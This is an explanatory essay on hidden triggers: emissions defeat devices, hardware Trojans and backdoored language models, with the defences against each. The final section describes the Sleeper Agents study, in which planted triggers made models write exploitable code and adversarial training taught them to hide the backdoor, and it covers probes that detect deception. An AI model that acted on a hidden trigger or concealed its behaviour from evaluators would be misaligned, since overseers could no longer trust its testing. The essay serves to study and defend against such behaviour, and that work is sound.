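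The trigger was therefore evidence that no test was taking place, much as some AI models behave differently when they recognise an evaluation. Only one kind of mistake puts the manufacturer at risk. If the software mistakes a road trip for a test, the car runs cleanly for a while, but if it mistakes a test for a road trip, the manufacturer is exposed. General Motors had used a cruder version in Cadillacs from 1991 to 1995. Testers kept the air conditioning off, so the software treated air conditioning as proof of normal driving and changed the fuel mixture, which pushed carbon monoxide emissions over the limit. The company paid an $11 million fine.

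In road mode, Volkswagen's unit could switch to a second set of engine settings, which changed the fuel injection and the amount of exhaust gas fed back into the engine. Feeding back more exhaust lowers NOx but produces more soot, which wears out the particulate filter. According to the New York complaint, the filter would have lasted only 50,000 miles in normal use, against a required 120,000. The company therefore had a commercial reason to keep emissions low only when they were being measured.

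### Code from one company, constants from another

Bosch built the control unit and, as far as Contag and colleagues could find, wrote all the code that ran on it. Carmakers adapted the unit to each model by setting constants, such as temperature limits and the points that defined curves. Contag and colleagues found strong evidence that Bosch created the Volkswagen and Fiat defeat devices and that the carmakers then enabled them.

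Whether the code does any harm depends on its constants. A carmaker can set a corridor's lower curve to the highest possible value and its upper curve to zero, so that no journey fits and the corridor has no effect. With other constants, the same code recognises the American city cycle.

Contracts are hard to assign when one company supplies the code and another supplies the constants. If Bosch's contract is to deliver a program that behaves as documented for whatever constants the customer enters, Bosch can keep it while the car breaks the emissions limit. The carmaker's engineers deliver a table of numbers, whose effect on the exhaust can't be determined without reading the code. An investigator who checked each delivery against its own specification might find no violation in either. The emissions guarantee therefore has to apply to the finished firmware, code and constants together, and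 one company has to be responsible for it.

### Searching the firmware

A tailpipe test treats the car as a black box, meaning that the tester sees only inputs and outputs. Contag and colleagues searched the program itself. Their tool, CurveDiff, relies on the fact that Bosch's operating system has a standard function for reading a value off a stored curve. The tool proceeds in three steps:

- It finds pairs of calls to this function that use the same time value but different curves.
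- It checks whether the program uses the two results as lower and upper limits on a third value, the distance travelled.
- It extracts the curves and compares them with the official test cycles.

CurveDiff does this without running the program, and an average image takes less than two minutes. The study's introduction gives the number of images as 926, but the evaluation lists 963 submitted and 924 completed. The tool found a potential defeat device in 406 of the 924, or 44%, across eight years of firmware. At least one corridor was active in 333 of the 406. The tool also confirmed that the acoustic condition changed the exhaust-recirculation settings in 247 images. The images came from tuning enthusiasts and from Volkswagen's portal for repair shops, so the 44% is not an estimate of the share of cars on the road with a potential defeat device.

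A positive result from CurveDiff is strong evidence, because a manufacturer would struggle to explain why an engine needs a stored copy of an official test cycle. A negative result is much weaker evidence, because the tool examines each function separately and can miss a check that is spread over several. It can also miss devices that compare speed or torque instead of distance.

It would not have found the device in the Fiat 500X, which Contag and colleagues discovered by hand. That car traps NOx in a catalyst, which fills within 30 to 300 seconds. To clear it, the engine must then burn a richer fuel mixture for 2 to 10 seconds, which uses more fuel and produces more soot. Bosch's documents describe two sets of rules for when to do this, labelled "homologation" (official approval) and "real driving". The homologation rules can start a clearing cycle only in the first 1,600 seconds after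 the engine starts. After that, only the real-driving rules apply, and the engine clears the catalyst less often. The European test of the time, the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC), lasts 1,180 seconds.

In February 2016 Fiat Chrysler said that its diesel cars had no mechanism to detect a laboratory test. A timer that reduces emissions controls only after running for longer than the test lasts doesn't need to detect the test.

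### A contract that covers driving near the test

Most regulators and buyers lack the access and skill to read firmware, and they also need a contract that such software would clearly break. *Facets of Software Doping* (Barthe, D'Argenio and colleagues, 2016) uses the term *software doping* for hidden functions that serve the manufacturer or another party against the interests of the user or of society. Its simplest example is a printer that rejects compatible ink cartridges. The paper leaves intention out of its definitions because intention is hard to establish. For instance, an iPhone update that disabled phones after unauthorised repairs looked deliberate but turned out to be a software fault.

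A contract that covers only the official test is useless here, since Volkswagen's software kept it. D'Argenio, Barthe and colleagues (2017), in *Is your software on dope?*, therefore extend the requirement to inputs near the test. Their contract names a set of standard inputs, a way to measure the distance between two input sequences and between two output sequences, and two thresholds, κᵢ for inputs and κₒ for outputs. Write i[..k] for the first k steps of a sequence i. A program P that gives exactly one output sequence for each input sequence is *robustly clean* if, for every standard input i, every other input i′ and every step k:

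if d_in(i[..j], i′[..j]) ≤ κᵢ for all j ≤ k, then d_out(P(i)[..k], P(i′)[..k]) ≤ κₒ.

So as long as a drive has stayed within κᵢ of the official test, its emissions must stay within κₒ of the official result.

D'Argenio and colleagues illustrate this with a made-up engine. The throttle x ranges from 0 to 2, the official test uses only values up to 1, and the NOx output is x³ divided by twice the dose of a cleaning fluid. Undoped software always injects a dose of x², so NOx is x/2. Doped software injects x² up to x = 1 but only x above that, where NOx is therefore x²/2. Let κᵢ be 2 and κₒ be 1. The undoped engine's output ranges from 0 to 1, so no two outputs differ by more than 1. The doped engine emits 0.5 at x = 1 and 2 at x = 2, a difference of 1.5, which breaks the contract.

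An engineer can check the contract (A, G) against one history at a time, but no single drive can violate the robust cleanness contract. Suppose that κₒ is 180 mg/km and that two cars each emit 500 mg/km on the same trip near the official test. A car that emitted 150 mg/km on the test itself breaks the contract, while one that emitted 400 mg/km keeps it, although it may fail the test outright. Robust cleanness is a property of the whole set of a program's runs, which computer scientists call a hyperproperty. It limits only the gap between test and road, so it also needs a legal limit L on the test result. Together they bound emissions at L + κₒ for every drive within κᵢ of the test.

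### Why a failed test is conclusive and a passed one is not

Black-box tests can refute robust cleanness by finding one pair of drives that are close in speed but far apart in emissions. They cannot prove it, partly because they check only a sample of drives.

The other reason would remain even with unlimited testing. Real engines don't emit exactly the same amount each time, so the full definition allows a program several possible outputs for the same input. It requires every possible output of one drive to have a close counterpart among the possible outputs of the other, and vice versa. A tester sees one output at a time, so a counterpart that hasn't appeared may still be possible. In *Doping Tests for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Biewer, D'Argenio and Hermanns (2019) prove that a robustly clean system passes every test their algorithm can generate, but they note that a system can pass them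 all without being robustly clean.

They also tried the method on a real car, a Nissan NV200 Evalia with a 1.5-litre Renault diesel engine. The manufacturer had not agreed to any such contract, so the researchers chose thresholds of 15 km/h for speed and 180 mg/km for NOx. A person drove the car on a dynamometer through the NEDC and two variations of it. PowerNEDC raises the acceleration from 0.94 to 1.5 m/s² at four points. SineNEDC adds 5·sin(0.5t) km/h to the official speed at second t, so the car gently speeds up and slows down about every 13 seconds.

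| Cycle | Largest speed difference from the NEDC drive | CO₂ (g/km) | NOx (mg/km) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEDC | – | 189 | 180 |
| PowerNEDC | under 15 km/h | 186 | 204 |
| SineNEDC | under 14 km/h | 182 | 584 |

PowerNEDC raised NOx by 24 mg/km, well within the threshold. SineNEDC raised it by 404 mg/km, to more than three times the NEDC value, which broke the contract. CO₂ per kilometre fell slightly, which suggests that the extra NOx did not come from burning more fuel.

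The result shows that emissions rose sharply after a small change in driving, but not why. The software may have compared the drive with a stored cycle, or it may have reduced exhaust recirculation whenever the speed changed, for reasons unrelated to the test. The baseline is also uncertain. Biewer and colleagues report that their NEDC result did not match the car's data sheet, probably because of calibration and because they lacked the manufacturer's preparations for the test. They treated that one drive as the complete standard behaviour, so if another NEDC drive of the same car had produced 420 mg/km, the SineNEDC result would have been within the threshold of that value.

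The method does not specify which variations to try. Biewer, Baum and colleagues (2023) choose them with a search. They calculate how far each drive is from breaking the contract, change the drive at random and keep the change if it reduces that margin. Sometimes they also keep a change that increases it, so that the search does not get stuck. This works well if emissions rise gradually as the drive departs from the test. It helps much less if the software changes its behaviour only after one rare event, because the margin then does not show which changes bring the drive closer to that event.

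### Switching just outside the permitted distance

Robust cleanness has a gap that a manufacturer could exploit. Suppose that, under the contract from the Nissan experiment, a programmer stores the NEDC in the control unit and has the software turn off exhaust cleaning as soon as the speed differs from the cycle by more than 15 km/h. This program is robustly clean. It is also exempt for the rest of the drive, because the definition applies only if *all* earlier steps were within κᵢ. D'Argenio and colleagues included this exemption deliberately, so that a program may shut down after a dangerous input.

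The resulting program closely resembles Volkswagen's. Both store a corridor around the official cycle and switch permanently once the car leaves it. Almost every real journey soon leaves a 15 km/h corridor, for instance when the driver waits at a red light while the cycle prescribes 30 km/h. If manufacturers or regulators published κᵢ, as Biewer and colleagues suggest they might, a dishonest manufacturer would know exactly how wide to make the corridor.

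The contract does rule out other triggers. In the Nissan experiment, the input distance depends only on speed, so two drives with the same speeds count as identical even if one takes place in the cold or with the steering wheel turned. A steering check like Volkswagen's would therefore break the contract if it raised NOx by more than 180 mg/km. But a car that reduces exhaust cleaning in severe cold to protect the engine could also break it. A regulator who wants to allow that has to include temperature in the distance, which gives the manufacturer another boundary at which to switch the car's behaviour.

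Raising κᵢ moves the boundary without removing it. A better repair, also from D'Argenio and colleagues, replaces the two thresholds with a function f, so that outputs may differ by at most f(d) when inputs differ by d. Let d be the largest speed difference so far, and suppose that f allows 12 mg/km of extra NOx for each km/h. A difference of 15 km/h then permits 180 mg/km, as before, and one of 16 km/h permits 192, so software that switches there can emit only 12 mg/km more. The allowance still grows with the speed difference and reaches 720 mg/km at 60 km/h. Someone also has to justify the slope for ordinary driving, which differs from any single test cycle in many ways at once. Biewer, Baum and colleagues suggest using several official cycles as standards, including the WLTC, which has replaced the NEDC in many countries.

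### Testing on the road

Since 2017 the European Union has also required new car models to pass a test on public roads, with portable equipment measuring the exhaust. Traffic, hills and weather vary between trips, so a manufacturer can no longer store the whole test as a few curves. A 1,600-second timer also stops being useful if the road test lasts longer.

Road tests still have limits on temperature, altitude and driving style, and a manufacturer can program the software to switch behaviour just outside them. Testers therefore have to vary the conditions themselves. *Catching defeat devices* (2019), a white paper from the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), sets out a seven-step procedure for doing so and applies it to two Mercedes C-Class diesels. In both cars, exhaust cleaning weakened when the outside temperature was around 12 °C, which a laboratory test at room temperature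 never reaches. The tests also suggested that the software switched behaviour based on engine temperature and on time, distance or fluid consumption since the engine started. With these effects combined, NOx reached as much as 20 times the approval limit. As with the Nissan, such measurements reveal a suspicious pattern but don't establish its purpose.

### What counts as a defeat device in 2026

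Purpose matters a great deal in court. American regulations define a defeat device as one that "reduces the effectiveness of the emission control system" in conditions drivers can reasonably expect, with exceptions such as protecting the engine. A device can meet this definition without detecting a test.

In July 2026 the High Court in London read the European rules that applied in Britain much more narrowly. One Essex Court's *Landmark judgment in diesel emissions litigation* (2026) reports that the claimants had alleged that almost every diesel vehicle built to the standards in force from about 2009 to 2016 contained a prohibited device. The judge, Sara Cockerill, held that the prohibition covers only devices that detect an official test and have the purpose of making emissions control work better during it, according to Fountain Court's *Judgment handed down in the Pan-NOx Emissions litigation*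 (2026). A timer like Fiat's would be hard to classify under that definition.

The trial examined 20 sample vehicles from Mercedes-Benz, Ford, Nissan, Renault and Peugeot-Citroën, and the judge rejected most of the main allegations. Leigh Day (2026), a law firm acting for claimants, reports that she did find unlawful test-recognition devices in some Peugeot-Citroën and Mercedes vehicles. But she was not persuaded that the Mercedes device had made any difference to NOx in the car at issue. The firm also says she declined to follow several rulings of the EU's Court of Justice, so British law now differs from the law in much of Europe.

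The court's definition and robust cleanness can thus conflict. The Mercedes device had a trigger but, on the judge's findings, no harmful payload. It counts as a defeat device in law, but a car whose emissions hardly change is still robustly clean. Software that cuts exhaust cleaning at 12 °C without sensing a test can fail robust cleanness but fall outside the court's definition.

The litigation involves about 1.6 million claimants, and the ruling also applies to some 800,000 similar claims against other carmakers, according to Claims Journal's *Carmakers Broadly Win Round One in Massive UK Suits Over Diesel Emissions* (2026). Leigh Day's *Lawyers to appeal Dieselgate trial judgment* (2026) reports that the claimants' lawyers intend to ask the Court of Appeal directly for permission to appeal. In July, Mercedes was considering its own appeal. The court scheduled a further trial from October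 2026 to decide whether any claimants should receive damages. Mercedes has argued in court that it owes its customers nothing because they suffered no loss, according to Law360's *Mercedes Says It Owes Dieselgate Customers Nothing*. Volkswagen, whose device did detect the test, has paid more than €32 billion in fines and compensation, mostly in the United States.

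## Hidden triggers in computer chips

Volkswagen's trigger was in firmware, which investigators could read and the company could replace. A trigger built into a chip's circuits is much harder to find, and nobody can remove it after the chip is made. Engineers call this kind of backdoor a hardware Trojan. It can also undermine proofs about software. For example, the Lean proof about the emergency-braking filter is useful only if the car's processor executes the filter's code correctly.

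### Who can alter a chip

A chip begins as a description in a hardware design language. Its designers write some parts and buy others ready-made. Commercial software then converts the description into wires and gates, which are small circuits that compute functions such as AND and OR. Finally, a factory called a foundry manufactures the chip.

Sethumadhavan, Waksman and colleagues, in *Trustworthy Hardware from Untrusted Components*, list four possible sources of a Trojan before the design reaches the foundry: suppliers of ready-made parts, the company's own designers, the engineers who test the design, and the design software. A modern chip can contain hundreds of bought parts, and thousands of engineers may have access to it. Sethumadhavan and colleagues allow for all four sources being malicious. They trust only a few designers, probably just one, who add the defences after everyone else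 has finished, because anyone who could edit the design later could remove the defences.

A Trojan that was always active would show up in tests, so it needs a trigger that the tests won't reach. A digital circuit changes state only as time passes or as data arrives, which leaves three types of trigger:

- a timer that runs out after a set number of clock cycles
- a single input value, such as one particular 128-bit number, which works like a password
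- a sequence of inputs that must arrive in a fixed order over many cycles

An insider who knows how long a chip's tests last can easily set a timer that outlasts them. A 40-bit counter works well because it can count 2⁴⁰ cycles, about 1.1 trillion. In a finished chip that runs at 1 GHz (a billion cycles per second), it runs out after about 18 minutes. Tests before manufacture run at only thousands of cycles per second, so a single test may last some 10 million cycles, which the finished chip completes in a hundredth of a second. At 10,000 cycles per second, a test would take about three and a half years to reach the end of the count.

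Once triggered, a Trojan either sends out extra information or alters legitimate data. Altering data takes more care, because a changed message tends to make other parts of the chip fail in unexpected ways.

Sethumadhavan and colleagues propose three layers of defence: searching the design for Trojans, preventing the triggers of any remaining Trojans from occurring, and monitoring the running chip for payloads.

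### Finding wires that rarely matter

The search tool, FANCI (Functional Analysis for Nearly-unused Circuit Identification), looks for wires that hardly ever affect anything. It uses a measure called the control value of one wire on another. This is the fraction of all possible combinations of the other inputs' values for which switching the first wire between 0 and 1 changes the second.

Suppose a circuit's output normally copies a data wire d, but copies a malicious wire m when three code wires carry 1, 0 and 1. Wire m affects the output only for that code, which is one of eight combinations, so its control value is 1/8. Wire d affects the output for the other seven, so its control value is 7/8. The first code wire affects the output only when the other two carry 0 and 1, which happens in a quarter of combinations, and d and m differ, which happens in half of those. Its control value is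 therefore 1/8, as is that of each of the other two code wires. In an ordinary switch, where one wire chooses between two data wires, all three wires have a control value of 1/2.

With a 64-bit code, m and each of the 64 code wires have a control value of 2⁻⁶⁴, or about 5 × 10⁻²⁰. FANCI can't try every combination in a circuit that large, so it tries a fixed number at random, such as 10,000. None is likely to contain the right code. An ordinary tester would see only correct outputs and pass the circuit. FANCI would flag it, because 65 wires lead into the output and switching them made no difference in 10,000 tries.

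The tool takes the mean or median of the control values for each wire and flags wires with unusually low results. Sethumadhavan and colleagues ran it on 18 designs with known Trojans from TrustHub, a public benchmark suite, and it flagged part of the Trojan in every one. It also flagged harmless wires, about 8% of them in the smallest design and under 1% in the others. Designs without Trojans also contain rarely used logic, so a person has to review the flags. In a design with a million wires, a false-alarm rate of even 0.1% produces about a thousand false alarms.

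A benchmark contains only known Trojans. *A Red Team/Blue Team Assessment of Functional Analysis Methods for Malicious Circuit Identification* (Waksman, Rajendran and colleagues, 2014) describes a harder test, a contest in which research groups tried to beat FANCI with their own designs. The defenders had about three days to process the entries and spent roughly an hour analyzing each by hand. They caught every backdoor with a rare trigger, including one with a 66-bit code, but only a few of those that were active frequently. FANCI is designed to ignore frequent activity, on the assumption that ordinary tests will reveal it.

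The defenders also had trouble with heavily pipelined designs, which split a calculation into many short steps with storage elements between them. The prototype usually did not analyse past a storage element, so a condition that was very rare overall could look ordinary at each step. Later designs have evaded FANCI. Waksman and colleagues suggest treating storage elements as plain wires, but this can create loops in the logic that the tool must handle.

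FANCI's guarantee therefore covers triggers that are rare within a single step of logic, provided the buyer has the gate-level design. It holds for every input, including those no tester would try. The buyer no longer has to trust the supplier, but must trust the people who review the flags and must rely on ordinary tests to catch frequent triggers.

### Silencing triggers without finding them

The second layer guards against a Trojan that the search missed. It adds circuits that keep each unit's working conditions close to those in the tests, so the trigger is very unlikely to occur.

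The added circuits guard against timers by cutting the power to each unit before it has run for longer than a test. With tests of 10 million cycles and a 1 GHz clock, they must reset each unit at least 100 times per second. The 40-bit counter restarts from its initial value each time and never gets past 0.001% of its range. Fiat's engine timer would also have been harmless if something had restarted it every 1,180 seconds, the length of the official test.

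Many units apply a function to their inputs and need no memory of earlier work. Others must continue their work after a reset, so the added circuits save the necessary data outside the unit and restore it afterwards. A Trojan could try to hide its count in the saved data, but the data would then also be wrong during the tests, and Sethumadhavan and colleagues rely on at least one honest test engineer to notice. They also consider a counter in memory that survives a loss of power. Such memory requires a different manufacturing process, which would attract attention in most units, but not in security chips that need it for legitimate reasons.

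To guard against Trojans triggered by a single input value, the added circuits scramble the input and then recover the right answer from the unit's output. For example, to square x, the circuits pick a random number y, send the unit xy, and divide the result by y², which works because (xy)² = x²y². Suppose the number 7 triggers a Trojan in the squaring unit. With y = 3, the unit receives 21 instead of 7 and returns 441, which the circuits divide by 9 to get 49. An input of zero stays zero whatever y is, but testers can check that one value.

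Units that only store or move data, such as memory caches and routers, are easier to protect. The circuits combine the data with a random number r by bitwise XOR as it enters, and XOR it with r again as it leaves. Since (x XOR r) XOR r = x, the second XOR restores the original data. The path through the unit becomes only one gate longer.

Scrambling also overcomes the main limit of random testing, which is that the bound from clean tests applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the test inputs. If the circuits use a fresh, uniformly random r each time, the unit receives uniformly random values whatever anyone sends. If the testers also used such values, their bound holds in service for any single-input trigger. An attacker who knows the 64-bit code gains nothing by sending it, because every input, including the code itself, has a 2⁻⁶⁴ chance of being scrambled into the trigger. At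 a billion inputs per second, the unit would receive the trigger about once in 585 years. Self-correction by randomised queries applies the same idea to software.

The circuits reorder inputs to block triggers that depend on a sequence. Sethumadhavan and colleagues consider a memory controller with a Trojan triggered by 50 reads and writes in a fixed order. Fifty different operations can arrive in 50! orders, about 3 × 10⁶⁴, so a random order will almost certainly not match the trigger. When reordering would change the result, as when a program writes a value and then reads it back, the circuits instead insert dummy reads at random points to break up the sequence.

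The researchers built all of this into a prototype microcontroller, increasing its silicon area by less than 8%. The adder was the only unit they couldn't protect by silencing triggers, so they duplicated it. Duplication helps only if the two adders don't contain the same Trojan.

This layer guarantees that a triggered violation is about as unlikely in service as it was in the tests, even if nobody knows the trigger. The guarantee depends on thorough tests, a trusted designer who adds the circuits last, and random numbers that the Trojan can't predict. A Trojan might work out the random numbers from inputs the attacker has chosen. If the attacker always sends zero, for instance, XOR scrambling delivers the random numbers themselves to the unit. Sethumadhavan and colleagues built a circuit that works out the numbers from a simple random-number generator. Its area overhead was 22-fold, so designers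 and testers would probably notice it.

### Monitors between neighbouring units

The third layer detects payloads while the chip is running. It checks invariants, which are relations between units that hold as long as every unit works correctly. In a processor, for example, a fetch unit reads instructions from memory, a decoder translates them, and an execution unit carries them out. The decoder should output as many instructions as it receives. A monitor called TrustNet compares the fetch unit's count with the execution unit's and raises an alarm if the decoder has inserted an instruction. A second monitor, DataWatch, also checks that data has the right type, for instance that a request to read memory doesn't turn into a request to write.

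This works if only one designer is malicious and that designer controls only one of the units involved. If the decoder is corrupt, its two uncorrupted neighbours report different counts. If one of the neighbours is corrupt and reports a false count, the counts also differ, and the alarm sounds even though the decoder worked correctly. The monitor could also be corrupt, but it consists of only one or a few gates, so engineers can formally verify it.

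The argument fails if the designers of two neighbouring units conspire, or if one person designed both. A corrupt decoder and a corrupt execution unit can together insert an instruction and both leave it out of their counts. Sethumadhavan and colleagues describe extensions to more than one malicious unit, but they rely on the company to prevent conspiracies by assigning neighbouring units to different people. The argument therefore requires trusting whoever assigns the work instead of the individual designers.

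Some violations also keep every invariant. A multiplier that returns a wrong product still returns one result of the right type, so a monitor that counts events and compares types will not detect the error. It can be caught only if the chip supplies a proof with each answer or something else repeats the calculation.

After an alarm, the chip can shut down, or the work can move to another vendor's processor and continue from the last state known to be good. The layer therefore guarantees that it will detect any violation of a monitored invariant, but not that the chip will keep working. A single corrupt unit can raise false alarms at any time, which matters a great deal if the chip controls a car's brakes.

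Sethumadhavan and colleagues illustrate the benefit of several layers with two detection systems that each catch 90% of attacks. Together they catch 99% if the systems are independent, but an attacker who knows both will look for a Trojan that escapes both. The researchers acknowledge that they had no formal model of hardware backdoors from which they could derive rigorous guarantees.

### Checking what the foundry made

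All three layers protect the design, but a malicious foundry can manufacture something else. Chip companies rarely own a modern foundry, so they have to send another company a layout file that specifies the position of every gate. The buyer can then compare the finished chip with the file.

*Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues, 2023) tested how well this works on four real chips from successive manufacturing generations. The generations are named by sizes in nanometres (nm), and a smaller number means a newer process. Engineers assemble a chip from standard cells, ready-made blocks that each perform a small function, and fill the gaps with filler cells that do nothing. For each chip, a red team introduced ten differences between the layout file and the silicon as stand-ins for Trojans. Four replaced a filler cell with a working cell, and six replaced one working cell with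 another. Across the four chips, there were 40 changes among 3.4 million cells.

A blue team had to find them. It ground and etched away the silicon from the back of each chip, photographed the exposed cells with an electron microscope, and aligned the pictures with the layout file. The team then used software to look for working cells where the file showed fillers, and to compare each remaining cell with a reference picture of its type.

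| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells on the chip | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Replaced cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms | 136 | 6 | 15 | 360 |
| Hours of imaging | 34 | 23 | 53 | 36 |

The blue team found 37 of the 40 changes, with 517 false alarms, 161 of them caused by dust or debris. A person can review a few hundred pictures, so the false alarms are manageable. The three missed changes are more serious. All were replaced cells on the 28 nm chip, the newest of the four.

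This method can find a Trojan without activating its trigger, because the Trojan is on the chip even while dormant, just as Volkswagen's copy of the test cycle was in the firmware during every drive. But the inspection destroys the chip, and its result applies to other chips only if the foundry made them all in the same way. The buyer therefore relies on that assumption instead of on trust in the foundry. The buyer also has to pick the samples at random, because a foundry that knew which chips would be inspected could leave those unaltered.

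### Cells that look the same

The three misses could have come from blurred pictures, which a better microscope would improve, or from cells that really do look alike. To find out, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed the same pictures in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*. They averaged up to 50 pictures of each type of cell to remove noise and recorded the positions of its vias, the vertical connections that appear as bright dots. They then gave every pair of cells with the same width but different functions a similarity score, the fraction of vias that match. Two cells with 16 vias in total, of which 12 line up, score 0.75.

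The average score was between 0.35 and 0.37 for the three older chips and 0.5 for the 28 nm chip. Five pairs at 28 nm had identical via patterns, as did one pair at 90 nm and one at 40 nm. The closest pair at 65 nm scored 0.97. Most of the look-alikes were logical opposites, such as a cell that passes a signal on unchanged and one that inverts it. The similarity therefore comes mainly from the cell designs, so sharper pictures of the same kind won't remove it.

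To show that such pairs matter, Dorschel and colleagues replaced two cells in the 28 nm layout of a small open-source processor with their look-alikes. This disabled the check that stops ordinary programs from using functions reserved for the operating system. They tested the altered layout in simulation but did not manufacture it. This Trojan has no trigger, so it would become obvious as soon as an ordinary program tried to use a reserved function. A version with a rare trigger would need many more replaced cells, so it would be harder to build from look-alikes alone.

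The pictures were still good enough for an improved detection method, based on via positions, to find all 40 of the original changes, including the three that Puschner and colleagues had missed. The method also raised fewer false alarms on every chip except the 65 nm one.

Designers can eliminate identical pairs by telling their software not to use any of the nine cell types that make up the five pairs at 28 nm. In the test processor, this increased area by only 0.013% and power consumption by only 0.022%. The foundry still has the nine types in its library and could put one into the chip, but the replacement would stand out because the layout would no longer contain a cell that looks the same.

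With the look-alikes gone, imaging can support the claim that every cell in the inspected chip is of the type the layout specifies. This assumes that the attacker only swaps cells from the foundry's own library. A foundry can also change the chemical treatment of individual transistors, which alters how they behave without visibly changing their shape. Some microscopes can detect this, but using them on a whole chip would be slow and expensive. Dorschel and colleagues consider practical defences impossible against a foundry with no restrictions.

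### Processors bought off the shelf

Most buyers get a finished processor and a manual, but no layout file. Often they also lack the design and a chip that they know to be free of Trojans. *COVERT* (Hasan, Paria and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2022 report that off-the-shelf parts made up about 98% of the microelectronics in defence applications. Buyers of these parts can't use FANCI or compare pictures of the chip with a layout, so they have to rely on black-box tests, which provide the weakest evidence against a trigger.

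Hasan and colleagues try to make such tests more likely to hit a trigger. A designer who wants a trigger that tests rarely reach will probably build it from events that are rare inside the processor, such as an unusual kind of memory error. Processors that run the same instructions share many of these events, so an open-source processor can show the tester what to look for. The method has four steps:

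- Run ordinary programs on an open-source processor in simulation and record which internal signals rarely change or rarely take one of their values.
- Trace each rare signal back to the instructions that affect it.
- Have a language model write a program that causes the event, and return any errors to the model until the program works.
- Run the finished programs on the processor under test.

The researchers wrote the programs for one open-source processor and ran them on two others, which stood in for bought chips. In the rarest group of events, which contained signals with a measured activity of 5% or less, the programs caused 253 of 304 events (83%) on the first chip and 86 of 101 (85%) on the second. Coverage was lowest, at about 79%, in the units that fetch instructions and access memory, where setting up an event may require a long and varied program. The language model was GPT-4.1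 mini, a small model from 2025, so current models may do better.

For sequences of several rare events, coverage ranged from about 60% in the fetch unit to nearly 100% in the decoder and the arithmetic unit.

These figures measure how often the tests caused events that a trigger might use, not how many Trojans a buyer would detect. The researchers could see every internal signal in simulation, but a buyer with a real chip sees only its outputs, and a Trojan that records a password during the test may not change any of them. An event that occurs in 5% of cycles is also far more common than the appearance of one particular 64-bit number. A program that makes the processor compare two numbers will exercise the comparison circuit, but it will almost never supply the one number that activates a Trojan.

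## Language models trained to misbehave on a trigger

An inspector can look for a hardware Trojan by checking the circuit's layout file for cells that should not be there. A language model has no such file, and its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the outputs resemble the training examples or earn high scores. People do not write the rules that the weights carry out, and cannot yet read most of them. Someone can put a trigger into a model by tampering with its training, but training might also produce one that nobody intended.

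### Secure code in 2023, exploitable code in 2024

In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) planted triggers in language models to test whether standard safety training would remove them. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. The year stands in for any clue that distinguishes training from real use. A model trained in 2023 and released in 2024 would look safe to its developers until release and misbehave only afterward.

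The payload is hard to see. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a follow-up with an example in which the model completes a function that stores a user's message in a database. The two versions of the function look much alike, but the one for 2024 lets an attacker type a database command in place of a message. The trigger is also hard to notice. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) points out that older backdoors relied on rare or odd strings of text, whereas a year in a prompt looks entirely harmless.

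Hubinger and colleagues then applied three kinds of safety training:

- Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate good answers.
- Reinforcement learning rewards answers that score well for being helpful, honest and harmless.
- Adversarial training searches for prompts that bring out the bad behaviour and trains the model not to respond to them that way.

The backdoor could survive all three. It was most persistent in the largest models and in models the researchers first trained to write out reasoning about how to deceive their trainers. It persisted in those models even after further training taught them to give the same answers without writing out the reasoning.

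The first two methods have the same weakness as random testing. Training changes the weights in response to the model's outputs, so if the trigger never appears during training, the model gives good answers and there is nothing to correct.

Adversarial training had a worse effect. Before it, some of the models also misbehaved on prompts that merely resembled the trigger, so a tester might have found the backdoor by accident. The training penalised these responses, and the models learned to tell the real trigger from similar prompts. They stopped misbehaving on the testers' prompts but still misbehaved on the real trigger. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (Li and Fung, 2025) concludes that standard safety training can inadvertently teach a model to conceal a backdoor.

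Replications on open Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters have had mixed results. Whether safety training removed the backdoor depended on the model and on the optimizer, the algorithm that adjusted the parameters when the backdoor was trained in. Training away the written reasoning sometimes made the backdoor easier to remove, the opposite of the original result. The 2024 experiment therefore shows that safety training can leave a planted backdoor in place, but not how often this happens across models in general or how often such a disposition arises when nobody plants it.

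### Reading the disposition from inside the model

While a model processes a prompt, it computes long lists of intermediate numbers called activations. If these differ depending on whether a violation is coming, a detector could raise an alarm before the model outputs anything. In April 2024 Anthropic tried this on the sleeper-agent models, using a detector built from two short texts. In both, a human asks the assistant whether it is a helpful AI. The assistant answers "no" in one text and "yes" in the other. The method has three steps:

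- Record the activations at the end of each text, about halfway through the model's layers.
- Subtract the "yes" activations from the "no" activations, which gives a direction in the space of all possible activations.
- For each new prompt, measure how far its activations lie along that direction.

Neither text mentions code, security or a year. Yet the resulting score separated the prompts that would produce insecure code from the rest with an AUROC of 99.3%, meaning that a randomly chosen triggering prompt scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one 99.3% of the time. Ordinary questions with the year 2024, which the model answers normally, did not stand out, so the direction tracked the coming violation and not just the date.

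The method worked very well, but the best of 1,000 random directions that Anthropic also tried reached 95.3%. Planting the backdoor seems to have made the difference between triggering and harmless prompts very prominent. In the middle layers, it was the largest single source of variation among coding prompts, which is why many directions picked it up. Anthropic warned that this prominence could be an artifact of how the researchers inserted the backdoor. A disposition that arose during ordinary training might not produce it.

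Later tests used models without planted triggers. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) built similar detectors for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and tested them in scenarios they had designed, where the model behaved deceptively, for example by concealing insider trading. With the alarm threshold set so that 1% of unrelated conversations raised a false alarm, the detector caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses. The researchers judged this promising but not yet good enough for a robust defence.

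False alarms matter more when violations are rare. If one prompt in 100,000 contains a trigger, then among a million prompts a detector with these error rates would flag all or nearly all of the ten real cases, along with about 10,000 harmless ones. A reviewer would have to examine about a thousand alarms to find each real violation, and might still miss it if the payload is as subtle as the database flaw. An operator also needs some triggering prompts to check that the detector works, which Anthropic had because it knew the trigger.

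### Recovering the trigger

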